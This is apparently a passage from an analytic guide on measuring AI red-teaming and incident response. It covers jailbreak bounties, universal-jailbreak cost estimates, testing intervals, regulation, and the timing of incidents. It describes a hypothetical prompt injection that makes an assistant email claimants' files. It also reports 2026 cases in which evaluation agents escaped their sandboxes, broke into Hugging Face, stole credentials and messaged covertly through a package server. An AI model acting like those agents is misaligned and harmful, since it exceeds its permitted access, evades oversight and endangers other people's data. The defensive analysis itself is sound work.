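- **The attempts are independent.** Sending almost the same prompt 300 times is not 300 separate tests.
- **The testers resemble the real attackers.** They need similar skills, tools and access.
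- **The system stays the same.** The limit applies to the configuration that the testers attacked.
- **The testers recognise every bypass.** If they overlook a quarter of them, 300 hours are worth only 225, and the limit becomes one bypass per 75 hours.

### Reading a developer's red-team hours

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty programme in which participants attacked a new version of Anthropic's classifiers for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. The test had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants found one, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that did this for all eight questions, which the company's researchers required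 for a universal jailbreak.

The 1,736 hours are the combined effort of all participants, so they don't show how long the safeguards held. One participant found a high-risk vulnerability in only 30 hours, but that isn't the typical time to bypass either, because it leaves out everyone who found nothing. Assuming a constant rate, the estimate is one high-risk vulnerability per 1,736 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 310 hours to about one per 68,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreaks, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate of one per 579 hours.

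The same research compares four versions of the system. Because the amount of testing varied, Cunningham and colleagues mainly measure robustness by vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, a rate that includes failed attempts. The last column below gives this as attempts per vulnerability.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
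| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The production system has the best result, but one vulnerability is weak evidence of an improvement. If the production system were no better than the two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The data are consistent with a large improvement, but they do not rule out a small one or none.

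The campaigns also differed because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two-stage system. It estimated the total hours from its logs, while participants reported their own discovery times.

The two-stage system shows why the choice of attackers matters. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 190,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The limit therefore applied only to attackers like the bounty participants.

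### The price of a universal jailbreak

The same calculations work with money as well as time. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used them for a public ranking of safeguards that it launched in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 prepared attacks on the flagship models of four companies. They drew 1,000 at random from more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

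The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of these, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and used the full set only if it again worked on at least half.

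| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-built attacks | Cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Bound: above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Bound: above $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks did best in the domains where the random ones had already done well, so the expert mainly exploited known weak points more effectively. The prices in the table come from the random search, so they overestimate what an attacker with this knowledge would pay.

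The researchers got the $58 by dividing the money they spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. This is the same calculation as the agency's 331 / 3, with dollars in place of hours. Timm and colleagues explain two weaknesses of this average in Appendix B of the report. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be minor variants of the same idea.

They therefore add a second calculation, for an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order and stops at the first success. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on a total of 103. With 103 requests, a test can distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with 80% power and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a candidate. The expected cost is the product of four factors:

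*price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates*

In an invented example, a query costs 2 cents and 20% of candidates pass the first check. The attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 queries per candidate, at a cost of 54 cents. If one candidate in 100 passes both checks, the search costs $54. If the successful candidates are similar enough to make the correction factor 1.5, it costs $81.

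On this calculation, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 in the chemical domain and $206 in cyber. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, which is apparently the simple average. It also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but in the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain.

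The amounts depend heavily on how the attacker works. If he skips the first check and tests every candidate in full, the median cost across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same in every variation Timm and colleagues tried. They point out that the estimate assumes the attacker already has the tools. A buyer can use the figures to compare models, but they aren't a reliable estimate of what an actual criminal would pay.

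When no attempt on a model succeeded, the formula would again require dividing by zero. FAR.AI instead applies the rule of three and calculates as if three attempts had succeeded, which yields $14,200. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. That wording is too strong, because the calculation gives a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent $1,420, a tenth of that, would still have roughly a 10% chance of success.

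The bound also depends on the size of the test. Doubling the number of unsuccessful candidates would double the bound, even if the model were unchanged. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all have the same bound of $14,200 in biology, so the bound cannot show which of the four is strongest there.

### Missed successes and adaptive attackers

FAR.AI's results depend on an automated judge, because there were several hundred thousand responses, too many to read by hand. A language model rates whether each response complies, whether it is relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains, and the judge combines the three ratings. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 responses by hand. The check, which included a second, blind review of the disagreements, showed that the judge had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the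 real successes.

The counts of 63 and 18 are probably too low, because missed successes can push an attack's score below the 75% criterion. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and only just qualify, while one that worked on 90% would score 69% and would not qualify.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes, so if its errors were spread evenly, a perfect attack would score only 67%. This makes the absence of biological jailbreaks less reassuring, though two findings suggest it is partly real. The providers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of the plain biological requests before the model answered. The same judge found ten biological jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3, so its errors cannot have been spread entirely evenly.

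Timm and colleagues argue that the errors do not affect the comparison between models, but their sample cannot show whether this is true for the strongest models. The reviewers found no real successes among the 100 responses sampled from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so nobody can use these responses to measure how often the judge misses one. To check for missed successes in its own test, the agency could have people read a random sample of the responses that the judge marked as failures, especially for models with no recorded bypass.

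FAR.AI also excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on earlier responses. The team considered them too expensive to run across so many combinations, although they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

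GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 prepared attacks in FAR.AI's test, yet AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. The experts adapted their attacks and had inside access, which explains the different results. Adding more prepared attacks to FAR.AI's test would raise the lower bound above $14,200, but the test would still not measure resistance to people who adapt their attacks and have inside access.

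Together with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily discoverable attack from a defined set of common techniques reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI wants a common minimum because attackers can switch to the weakest model. It based the standard on defences that several developers already use, and suggests that governments make it a condition of procurement.

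Such a condition would work well for rejecting products, because a single confirmed universal jailbreak shows that a model fails the standard. A pass is a censored result that covers only the techniques tested.

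## Deciding how often to red-team and what to count

Products and attack techniques change after a red-team test, so the benefits agency has to test its assistant again. It can do this on fixed dates, after particular events, or continuously.

### Calendar, events or continuous testing

Fixed dates are easy to budget for and supervise. Anyone can check whether the March exercise took place, and the agency can't skip it because it thinks nothing has changed, which is useful because a vendor may have changed a filter without telling its customers. But the dates aren't tied to the risk. If the agency gives the assistant its letter-sending tool on 2 April and the next exercise starts on 1 July, the tool runs untested for three months.

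Testing after events avoids this delay. The agency should list the events in advance. Otherwise staff will have to decide whether a change is big enough to test just when they are under pressure to release it. The list could contain:

- a new model or model version;
- a new tool, data source or permission;
- a changed safeguard, including a filter that the agency relaxes after complaints from claimants;
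- a newly published weakness in this product or a similar one.

The agency can test new models, tools and safeguards before claimants use them. It has less time to test for a published weakness, because attackers may already be exploiting it. The weakness won't appear in the agency's own change log either, so someone has to follow news from researchers and vendors. The contract also has to require the vendor to announce changes, or the agency will miss many of the events on its list.

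Continuous testing usually means automated attacks, a bug bounty, or both. A script that runs every night costs little and is good at checking that old bypasses stay blocked. If an update makes one work again, the agency finds out the next morning. The script is much less likely to find a weakness that its authors did not think of.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses, so it brings in people with different ideas, but the agency doesn't control how hard they try. A month without reports may mean the safeguards are strong or participants have lost interest. In Anthropic's bounty programme, participants missed universal jailbreaks that experts outside the programme found.

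Most agencies will want a combination, such as a nightly script that tests known bypasses, a short test before each change and a longer exercise on fixed dates. How often to hold the longer exercise depends on how much it finds.

### How long a weakness goes undiscovered

Suppose the agency tests every T days, and each test has a probability p of finding a given weakness, whatever happened in earlier tests. The weakness appears at a random moment between two tests. The expected time until the agency discovers it follows in three steps:

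1. The next test is on average T/2 days away.
2. The agency needs an average of 1/p tests. If this average is N, the agency always needs one test, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.
3. The first test comes after T/2 days, and each of the other 1/p − 1 tests adds T days.

The expected exposure before discovery is therefore:

*T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)*

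A weakness goes undiscovered for an average of 135 days with quarterly tests (T = 90) that find it half the time, and 285 days with monthly tests (T = 30) that find it one time in ten. So an agency that reports twelve exercises a year may leave a weakness undiscovered for about twice as long as one that reports four. Its monthly tests would have to find the weakness one time in five (p = 0.2) to match the quarterly ones.

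The formula stops at discovery. If the repair takes another 60 days, an attacker has those 60 days as well.

Testing a change before release also reduces exposure to weaknesses the change introduces. If the agency tests the change before it goes live and then every T days, it removes the average wait of T/2 for the first test. For quarterly tests with p = 0.5, the expected exposure falls from 135 days to 90, and half of these weaknesses never reach the live product.

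Splitting the same hours of work into more exercises reduces expected exposure only slightly. Suppose the agency replaces its 120-hour quarterly exercise with three monthly exercises of 40 hours. If every hour has the same chance of finding the weakness, p falls from 0.5 to about 0.21, and the expected exposure falls from 135 days to 130. The total number of hours matters far more than the number of exercises. Shorter exercises can even be worse, because they miss any weakness that takes longer to find than the exercise lasts.

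### Repeating the same test

The formula assumes that a weakness missed in one test has the same chance of being missed in the next. This is rarely true if the agency hires the same firm to try the same requests, because a method that missed the weakness in January will probably miss it again in April.

In the extreme case, the test is a script that always finds the same half of all weaknesses. It finds that half after an average of 45 days and never finds the rest. Four runs of the script therefore miss 50% of weaknesses, whereas four independent tests with p = 0.5 would miss about 6% (0.5⁴).

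In a milder, more realistic case, half the weaknesses are easy to find and half are hard. Each test has a 0.9 probability of finding each easy weakness and a 0.1 probability of finding each hard one, so the average is still 0.5. With quarterly tests, the easy weaknesses stay undiscovered for 55 days and the hard ones for 855, so the average exposure is 455 days, more than three times the 135 days in the simple calculation. The hard weaknesses dominate the average because 1/p rises steeply when p is small. For any mix of weaknesses with an average p of 0.5, the average exposure is at least 135 days.

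Repeating a test on an AI system has some value, because a model may refuse a request on one day and answer it on another. But repeating the same requests still tests the same part of the system. The agency can make its tests more independent by changing the testers, the requests, the languages and the route of attack, for instance from the chat window to uploaded documents. It should also keep part of the test fixed so that it can compare results over time.

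The agency can estimate p by planting weaknesses. Before an exercise, staff switch off individual filter rules or add excessive permissions on the test copy, without telling the red team. If the team finds 6 of 12 planted weaknesses, p is about 0.5 for weaknesses of that kind. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.21 to 0.79, so the expected exposure with quarterly tests could be anywhere from about 70 to 380 days. Real weaknesses may also be harder to find than those the staff thought of.

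### What to report with the count

Two invented vendors bid for the agency's next contract. Both state that they red-teamed their assistant four times last year.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 4 | 4 |
| Hours and skill | 8 hours each, by developers with prepared prompts | 120 hours each, by three professional testers |
| Scope covered | The model alone | The whole product, including tools, permissions and uploaded documents |
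| Independence | Employees who report to the product manager | An outside firm whose reports also go to buyers |
| Access given | Ordinary account | Ordinary account first, then a view of the filters' decisions |
| Findings by severity | None | 3 severe, 9 minor |
| Share fixed | Not applicable | 10 of 12, including 2 severe |
| Share retested and closed | Not applicable | 7 of 12, including 1 severe |

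Vendor A has barely tested its product, as the other rows show, even though the vendors look equal by number of exercises and Vendor A looks better by number of findings. Those rows also give the agency a reason to question Vendor B, which has proof of repair for only one of its three severe weaknesses.

The agency should ask for shares of all findings, with the severe ones listed separately. A vendor that fixed the nine minor weaknesses and ignored the severe ones could truthfully report that it had fixed 75%. "Fixed" and "retested" also need separate rows. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 after AISI's test, but AISI could not verify the changes, so they would belong only in the "fixed" row.

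Vendor A's "none" could mean that there was nothing to find, or that the team was too inexperienced, ran out of time, attacked the wrong part of the system or failed to recognise a bypass. The result is more reassuring when p is higher. Suppose the agency thought there was a 50% chance that the product had a particular severe weakness. If the test would find that weakness nine times out of ten, a result of "none" lowers the chance to 9%. If the test would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 47%. An empty report is therefore much more useful if it also includes how many planted weaknesses the team found.

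### Intervals in existing rules

The EU's financial sector has the most detailed rules. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected banks, insurers and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests (TLPT), in which a red team attacks the firm's live systems as its most plausible attackers would. Article 26, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, though the supervisor can shorten or lengthen that interval to suit the firm's risk profile and circumstances.

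The act's technical standards, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), also regulate the quality of the test:

- **Effort:** The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks and covers at least three scenarios.
- **Skill:** An external red team has a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Firms may depart from this only in exceptional circumstances.
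- **Independence:** Firms may use their own testers if the authority approves, but they must hire external ones for every third test.
- **Scope and access:** The authority approves the scope. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.
- **Secrecy:** The firm's defenders do not know about the test, because they would otherwise be more alert than usual.
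- **Follow-up:** For each finding, the firm submits a root cause, a proposed repair and an expected completion date.

These rules cover most of the rows in the vendor table. But the follow-up is only a plan for repairs, so a supervisor still needs a retest to know whether the repair worked. The results should also list any leg-ups (help given to the red team), since a team that started inside the network did not have to get past the outer defences.

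Three years between threat-led tests is a long time for a system whose model may change several times a year. Even if each test finds every weakness, weaknesses go undetected for an average of 18 months. DORA also provides for other tests. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor, lists tests after major changes, incidents or upgrades, and at least yearly tests for critical systems. The threat-led tests cover critical or important functions, so they include a bank's AI assistant only if it supports such a function.

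The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) relies more on events. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Signatories choose trigger points for lighter evaluations, such as a date, an amount of training compute or wider user access. They carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and again if something, such as a new tool, a serious incident or a near miss, materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the cause is the developer's own change to the model, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing that change.

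The code also commits signatories to sending the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip this if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model. They also need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a new report doesn't prove that they ran a new red-team exercise.

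According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model version with the fewest safety measures. Testing that version measures the model's capabilities but not the safeguards of the released product.

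FedRAMP certifies cloud services for use by US federal agencies. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment at least once a year for all but the lowest class of certificate. Under Rev5, the older of two certification paths, the yearly assessment covers penetration testing in Class B, and independent penetration testing and red-team exercises in Classes C and D. Providers can already adopt these rules, which become mandatory in January 2027. After that date, providers have a grace period until their next assessment.

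Two of these rules would also suit AI contracts. Assessors must check at a technical level that a measure works, not just read documents or look at screenshots. Under Rev5, the next assessment must include any control with a negative finding, which makes a retest compulsory, though possibly a year later. But FedRAMP sets no minimum length for the exercises in this ruleset, and its Rev5 list contains no controls specific to AI. A red team could presumably meet the requirement by attacking servers and staff accounts without sending the language model any harmful requests.

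The exposure formula gives a rough idea of what these intervals mean on their own, without any tests triggered by events:

| Rule | Longest regular interval | Expected exposure if p = 0.5 | Expected exposure if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, threat-led test | 3 years | 4.5 years | 18 months |
| FedRAMP, independent assessment | 1 year | 18 months | 6 months |
| EU code, updated model report | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |

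The last row may overstate how often testing happens because it counts every updated report as a new test. For the benefits agency, all three intervals are too long to be the only protection against a weakness that could reveal a claimant's address. The agency can take the minimum effort and rules for testers from DORA, the list of events from the EU code, and the compulsory retest from FedRAMP, but with a much shorter deadline for the retest.

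### How often outsiders test AI systems

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents using public information up to the end of 2025. It found documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. It found no information about such testing for 23 agents, and no disclosed results of internal safety tests for 25.

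These products may have been tested even where information is missing. The researchers ran no tests themselves, and only 4 of the 30 companies provided substantive comments when given four weeks to correct the entries. Some vendors may share reports with customers under confidentiality agreements, so the buyer should ask for them rather than assume they exist.

Safety information is missing most often for enterprise agents, the products an agency is most likely to buy. In the index, 66% of their safety fields are empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. An outside firm did penetration testing on HubSpot's Breeze agents, which companies use to automate office work, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. A buyer could truthfully record this as one outside test without learning how well the product resists attack.

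Almost all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so outside tests of those models are somewhat relevant, but they do not cover the tools, memory and permissions that an agent's developer adds. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own.

Eighteen of the agents have a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure programme. This figure combines two different things, because a disclosure programme may offer only an address for reports. Having either one does not show how many people looked for weaknesses.

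The 2026 system cards describe much more outside testing for some flagship models, such as the tests of GPT-5.6 by AISI and four private organisations. This testing is triggered by an event, the launch of a model. When the benefits agency connects such a model to its case database half a year later, probably only the agency can arrange a test of the two together.

### Security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent AI red-teaming exercises and the research literature. They found that it remained unclear what red-teaming meant and what role it could play in regulation. They considered it potentially valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on security theatre, a display of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. To make exercises more informative, they drew up a list of questions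 for organisers.

Their survey dates from January 2024 and describes an early stage of the practice. The 2026 system cards report the criteria, access and results of some tests in far more detail. But the criticism still applies to a bid like Vendor A's, which offers four exercises as evidence of security without making clear what the testers did.

Practitioners have raised similar doubts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts are effective. It describes red-teaming as an attempt to go beyond testing the model by imitating real attacks on complete systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for focusing on technical flaws in models, and treats red-teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools.

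In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, define red-teaming as the third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. They treat it as one part of AI testing and evaluation, which is itself part of software testing and evaluation, a discipline more than four decades old. Red-teaming can't reveal every risk, but on this view it doesn't have to, because other tests should cover the rest.

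Spring and Bawa point out that software failures could be hard to reproduce long before AI, although this difficulty is a common reason for treating AI as a special case. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault lay in the order in which the machine carried out certain operations, so it appeared unpredictably. Such a fault has a very low p in the exposure formula, so a few more runs of the same test would probably not have revealed it.

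They argue against the claim that red-teaming is a cure-all, but this does not establish that any particular exercise is good at finding weaknesses. Establishing that still requires the hours, the scope and preferably the planted weaknesses. The definition also affects the count, because if only third parties can red-team, Vendor A's four exercises by its own developers count as zero. An agency that uses a broader definition should at least list internal and outside exercises separately.

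The benefits agency also needs other tests. It might have caught the error behind its 300 misdirected files with an ordinary software test, by giving the assistant a few hundred realistic tasks and counting how many letters went to the wrong address.

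## Timing an incident from first action to verified repair

Some weaknesses will get past every test, so the benefits agency also needs to know how well it handles the incidents that follow. Suppose someone hides an instruction in an uploaded document, and the assistant starts emailing claimants' files to an outside address. The agency later writes down what happened:

| Point in time | What happened | When |
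|---|---|---|
| First action | The assistant sent the first file | Monday, 9:00 |
| Alert | The monitoring system flagged the emails | Wednesday, 14:00 |
| Detection | An employee read the alert and recognised the problem | Wednesday, 15:30 |
| Containment | The agency switched off the email tool | Wednesday, 16:00 |
| Attribution | Investigators traced the emails to the uploaded document | Thursday, 11:00 |
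| Notification | The agency told the affected claimants | Friday, 10:00 |
| Repair | The vendor installed a new filter | Monday of week 2, 17:00 |
| Retest | The red team repeated the attack without success | Tuesday of week 3, 12:00 |

A response time is meaningful only if its start and end are stated. The agency's could be 30 minutes (detection to containment), 2 hours (alert to containment), 55 hours (first action to containment), 5 days (detection to repair) or 13 days (detection to retest). A vendor that promised a response time of under an hour would have kept that promise by the first measure, even though files were leaving the agency for more than two days.

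Time to contain, time to notify and time to verified repair all start at detection, so they overlap and shouldn't be added together. Adding time to detect and time to contain gives the period in which the assistant could do harm, which here is 54.5 + 0.5 = 55 hours.

The steps can also happen in a different order. An organisation may repair a weakness before it knows who used it, or warn the public before the repair is finished. Contracts should therefore require the vendor to provide the timestamp for each step, with its time zone and source log, so that anyone who has them can calculate the time between any two steps, which is impossible from an average alone.

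### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI got out of their isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve their test tasks. Later that month, agents in an AISI evaluation took the 19 unauthorised actions described in the first section. The third case concerns access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

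The Hugging Face case has two columns because the victim and the developer noticed different things at different times. Times of day in both are in UTC, and a dash marks a step without a date.

| | AISI's evaluation | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI, the developer | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 25 July | 11 July, 04:38 | 8 July, 00:06 | 18 June |
| Detection | 28 July, morning | Probably 13 July | 19 July, 12:03 | August |
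| Containment | Within an hour of the alert | 13 July, by about 14:14 | Began 19 July, 17:37; new runs blocked by 20 July | – |
| Attribution | 28 July | 20 July | 20 July | – |
| Notification | Public: 4 August | Public: 16 July | Hugging Face: 20 July; public: 21 July | Government: 10 September |
| Repair | New controls in progress in August | Entry routes closed by 16 July | In stages from 20 July | – |
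| Retest | – | – | Patches validated with the software's developer, undated | – |

### An hour to contain, three days to detect

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fast response. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

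But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, about three days earlier. If AISI had contained the incident in half the time, the agents would have been active for half an hour less. A daily check of the runs could have shortened their activity by about two days, provided the person checking recognised what the agents were doing.

AISI says its general security monitoring caught the traffic only after the fact because it had no dedicated monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now introducing such monitoring and tightening controls on internet access.

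The report also uses two starting points for the same response time. In one passage, AISI contains the incident within roughly an hour of "discovery", and in another within an hour of the alert. The difference hardly matters when people start reading within minutes of the alert. At the benefits agency, where the alert sat unread for 90 minutes, the response time would be 2 hours measured from the alert but 30 minutes measured from discovery.

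### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion began on 9 or 11 July

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of about 17,600 logged actions, begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. But in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to between 11 and 13 July.

At 02:28 on 9 July, the activity was still confined to a third party's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production machine came at 04:38 on 11 July, according to the table of key events in OpenAI's report. The last recorded action followed 57.6 hours later, at 14:14 on 13 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian-links, 2026) quotes a similar estimate from Hugging Face of roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

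For Hugging Face, then, timing starts on 11 July, when the agents entered its production systems. A supervisor who started from 9 July would blame the company for the two days before that. One could argue for 10 July, when an agent confirmed that leaked credentials of Hugging Face users gave it write access. That was unauthorised use of customers' accounts, but it did not yet affect the company's own machines.

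OpenAI was responsible for keeping the agents off the internet, so its response time starts earlier, at 00:06 on 8 July, when they first got through its rebuilt controls.

Even precise timestamps can conflict. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), an IT firm's summary of the victim's account, reports that agents ran commands with full administrator rights in the third-party sandbox from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI lists the first command there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. Hugging Face and OpenAI probably relied on different logs, so each timestamp needs its source next to it.

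### When Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the hour of detection. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". According to noze, the agents' last action came after the security team had cut network access. The company therefore most likely detected the intrusion on Monday 13 July, before 14:14. If so, the time to detect was between 43 and 58 hours, and the time to contain was at most about 14 hours.

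Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The benefits agency can work out what it would gain from the same change. If its staff read alerts only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, an alert that arrives on Friday evening may wait up to 64 hours. Each of the other four nights adds a gap of up to 16 hours. For alerts that arrive at random times, the average wait is the sum of the squared gaps, divided by twice the 168 hours in a week:

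*(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 168) ≈ 15 hours*

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, so an average delay of 15 hours would have been too long.

### Alerts that people saw but did not act on

An alert doesn't always lead to a response. Several layers of Hugging Face's security system produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that the company didn't give them enough priority or connect them in time.

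OpenAI had warnings well before July. Its agents were using Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages, to exchange messages and reach the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI lists these early signals:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
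- On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They opened a security incident and took the server offline.

OpenAI reacted quickly if detection means the opening of the incident on 5 July, since it had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours later. But if detection means the alert on 27 June, the compromised server stayed online for eight days after detection.

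OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If an organisation starts timing only when it declares an incident, its measured response time is shorter whenever staff wrongly dismiss an early alert. But investigators who know the outcome can nearly always find some faint earlier sign, and it would be unfair to the people on duty to start timing from every such sign.

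A workable rule is to start timing from the first alert that a person reviewed and that later proved to be part of the incident. The record should also include the time of the formal declaration, because a long delay between that alert and the declaration suggests a problem with judgement or escalation, which better sensors would not solve.

Response times also depend on where one incident ends and another begins. OpenAI could count the events of 5 July and 19 July as two incidents, each with a response measured in hours. It could also count them as part of a single failure to contain its agents, which lasted about eight weeks, from late May until 20 July. A supervisor should ask whether any incident in a company's statistics continues or repeats an earlier one.

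### How OpenAI learned that it was the source

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know which model the agent used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems. The activity was separate from the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials revoked, and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black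 Hat security conference.

Hugging Face therefore took about two days to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI took about nine to recognise its part in it. A single "time to detect" would hide this difference, as well as the fact that Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI recognised its role.

A victim can contain an attack without knowing its source, as Hugging Face did by cutting off access and replacing its credentials. But the victim can't shut down that source. On 19 July, agents were still gaining new privileges inside OpenAI's research environment. Other organisations remained at risk during the week between containment at Hugging Face and attribution.

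A public body may take just as long to trace an attack to its source. If an outside agent breaks into the benefits agency, the agency may see only a cloud provider's IP address. It could shorten the search by agreeing in advance with its model vendors on a contact who can check their logs at any hour.

### Choosing the end of containment

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and its responders began to stop the active runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the evaluation task.

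The shutdown itself went on for days, so OpenAI could choose between several end points:

| What OpenAI had done | Date | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Begun to stop the active runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |
| Blocked all new runs of the evaluation | By 20 July | 1 day |
| Reported all work with the model family shut down | 23 July | 4 days |
| Stopped all training and use of the main model | 25 July | 6 days |
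| Found and shut down one more version | 29 July | 10 days |

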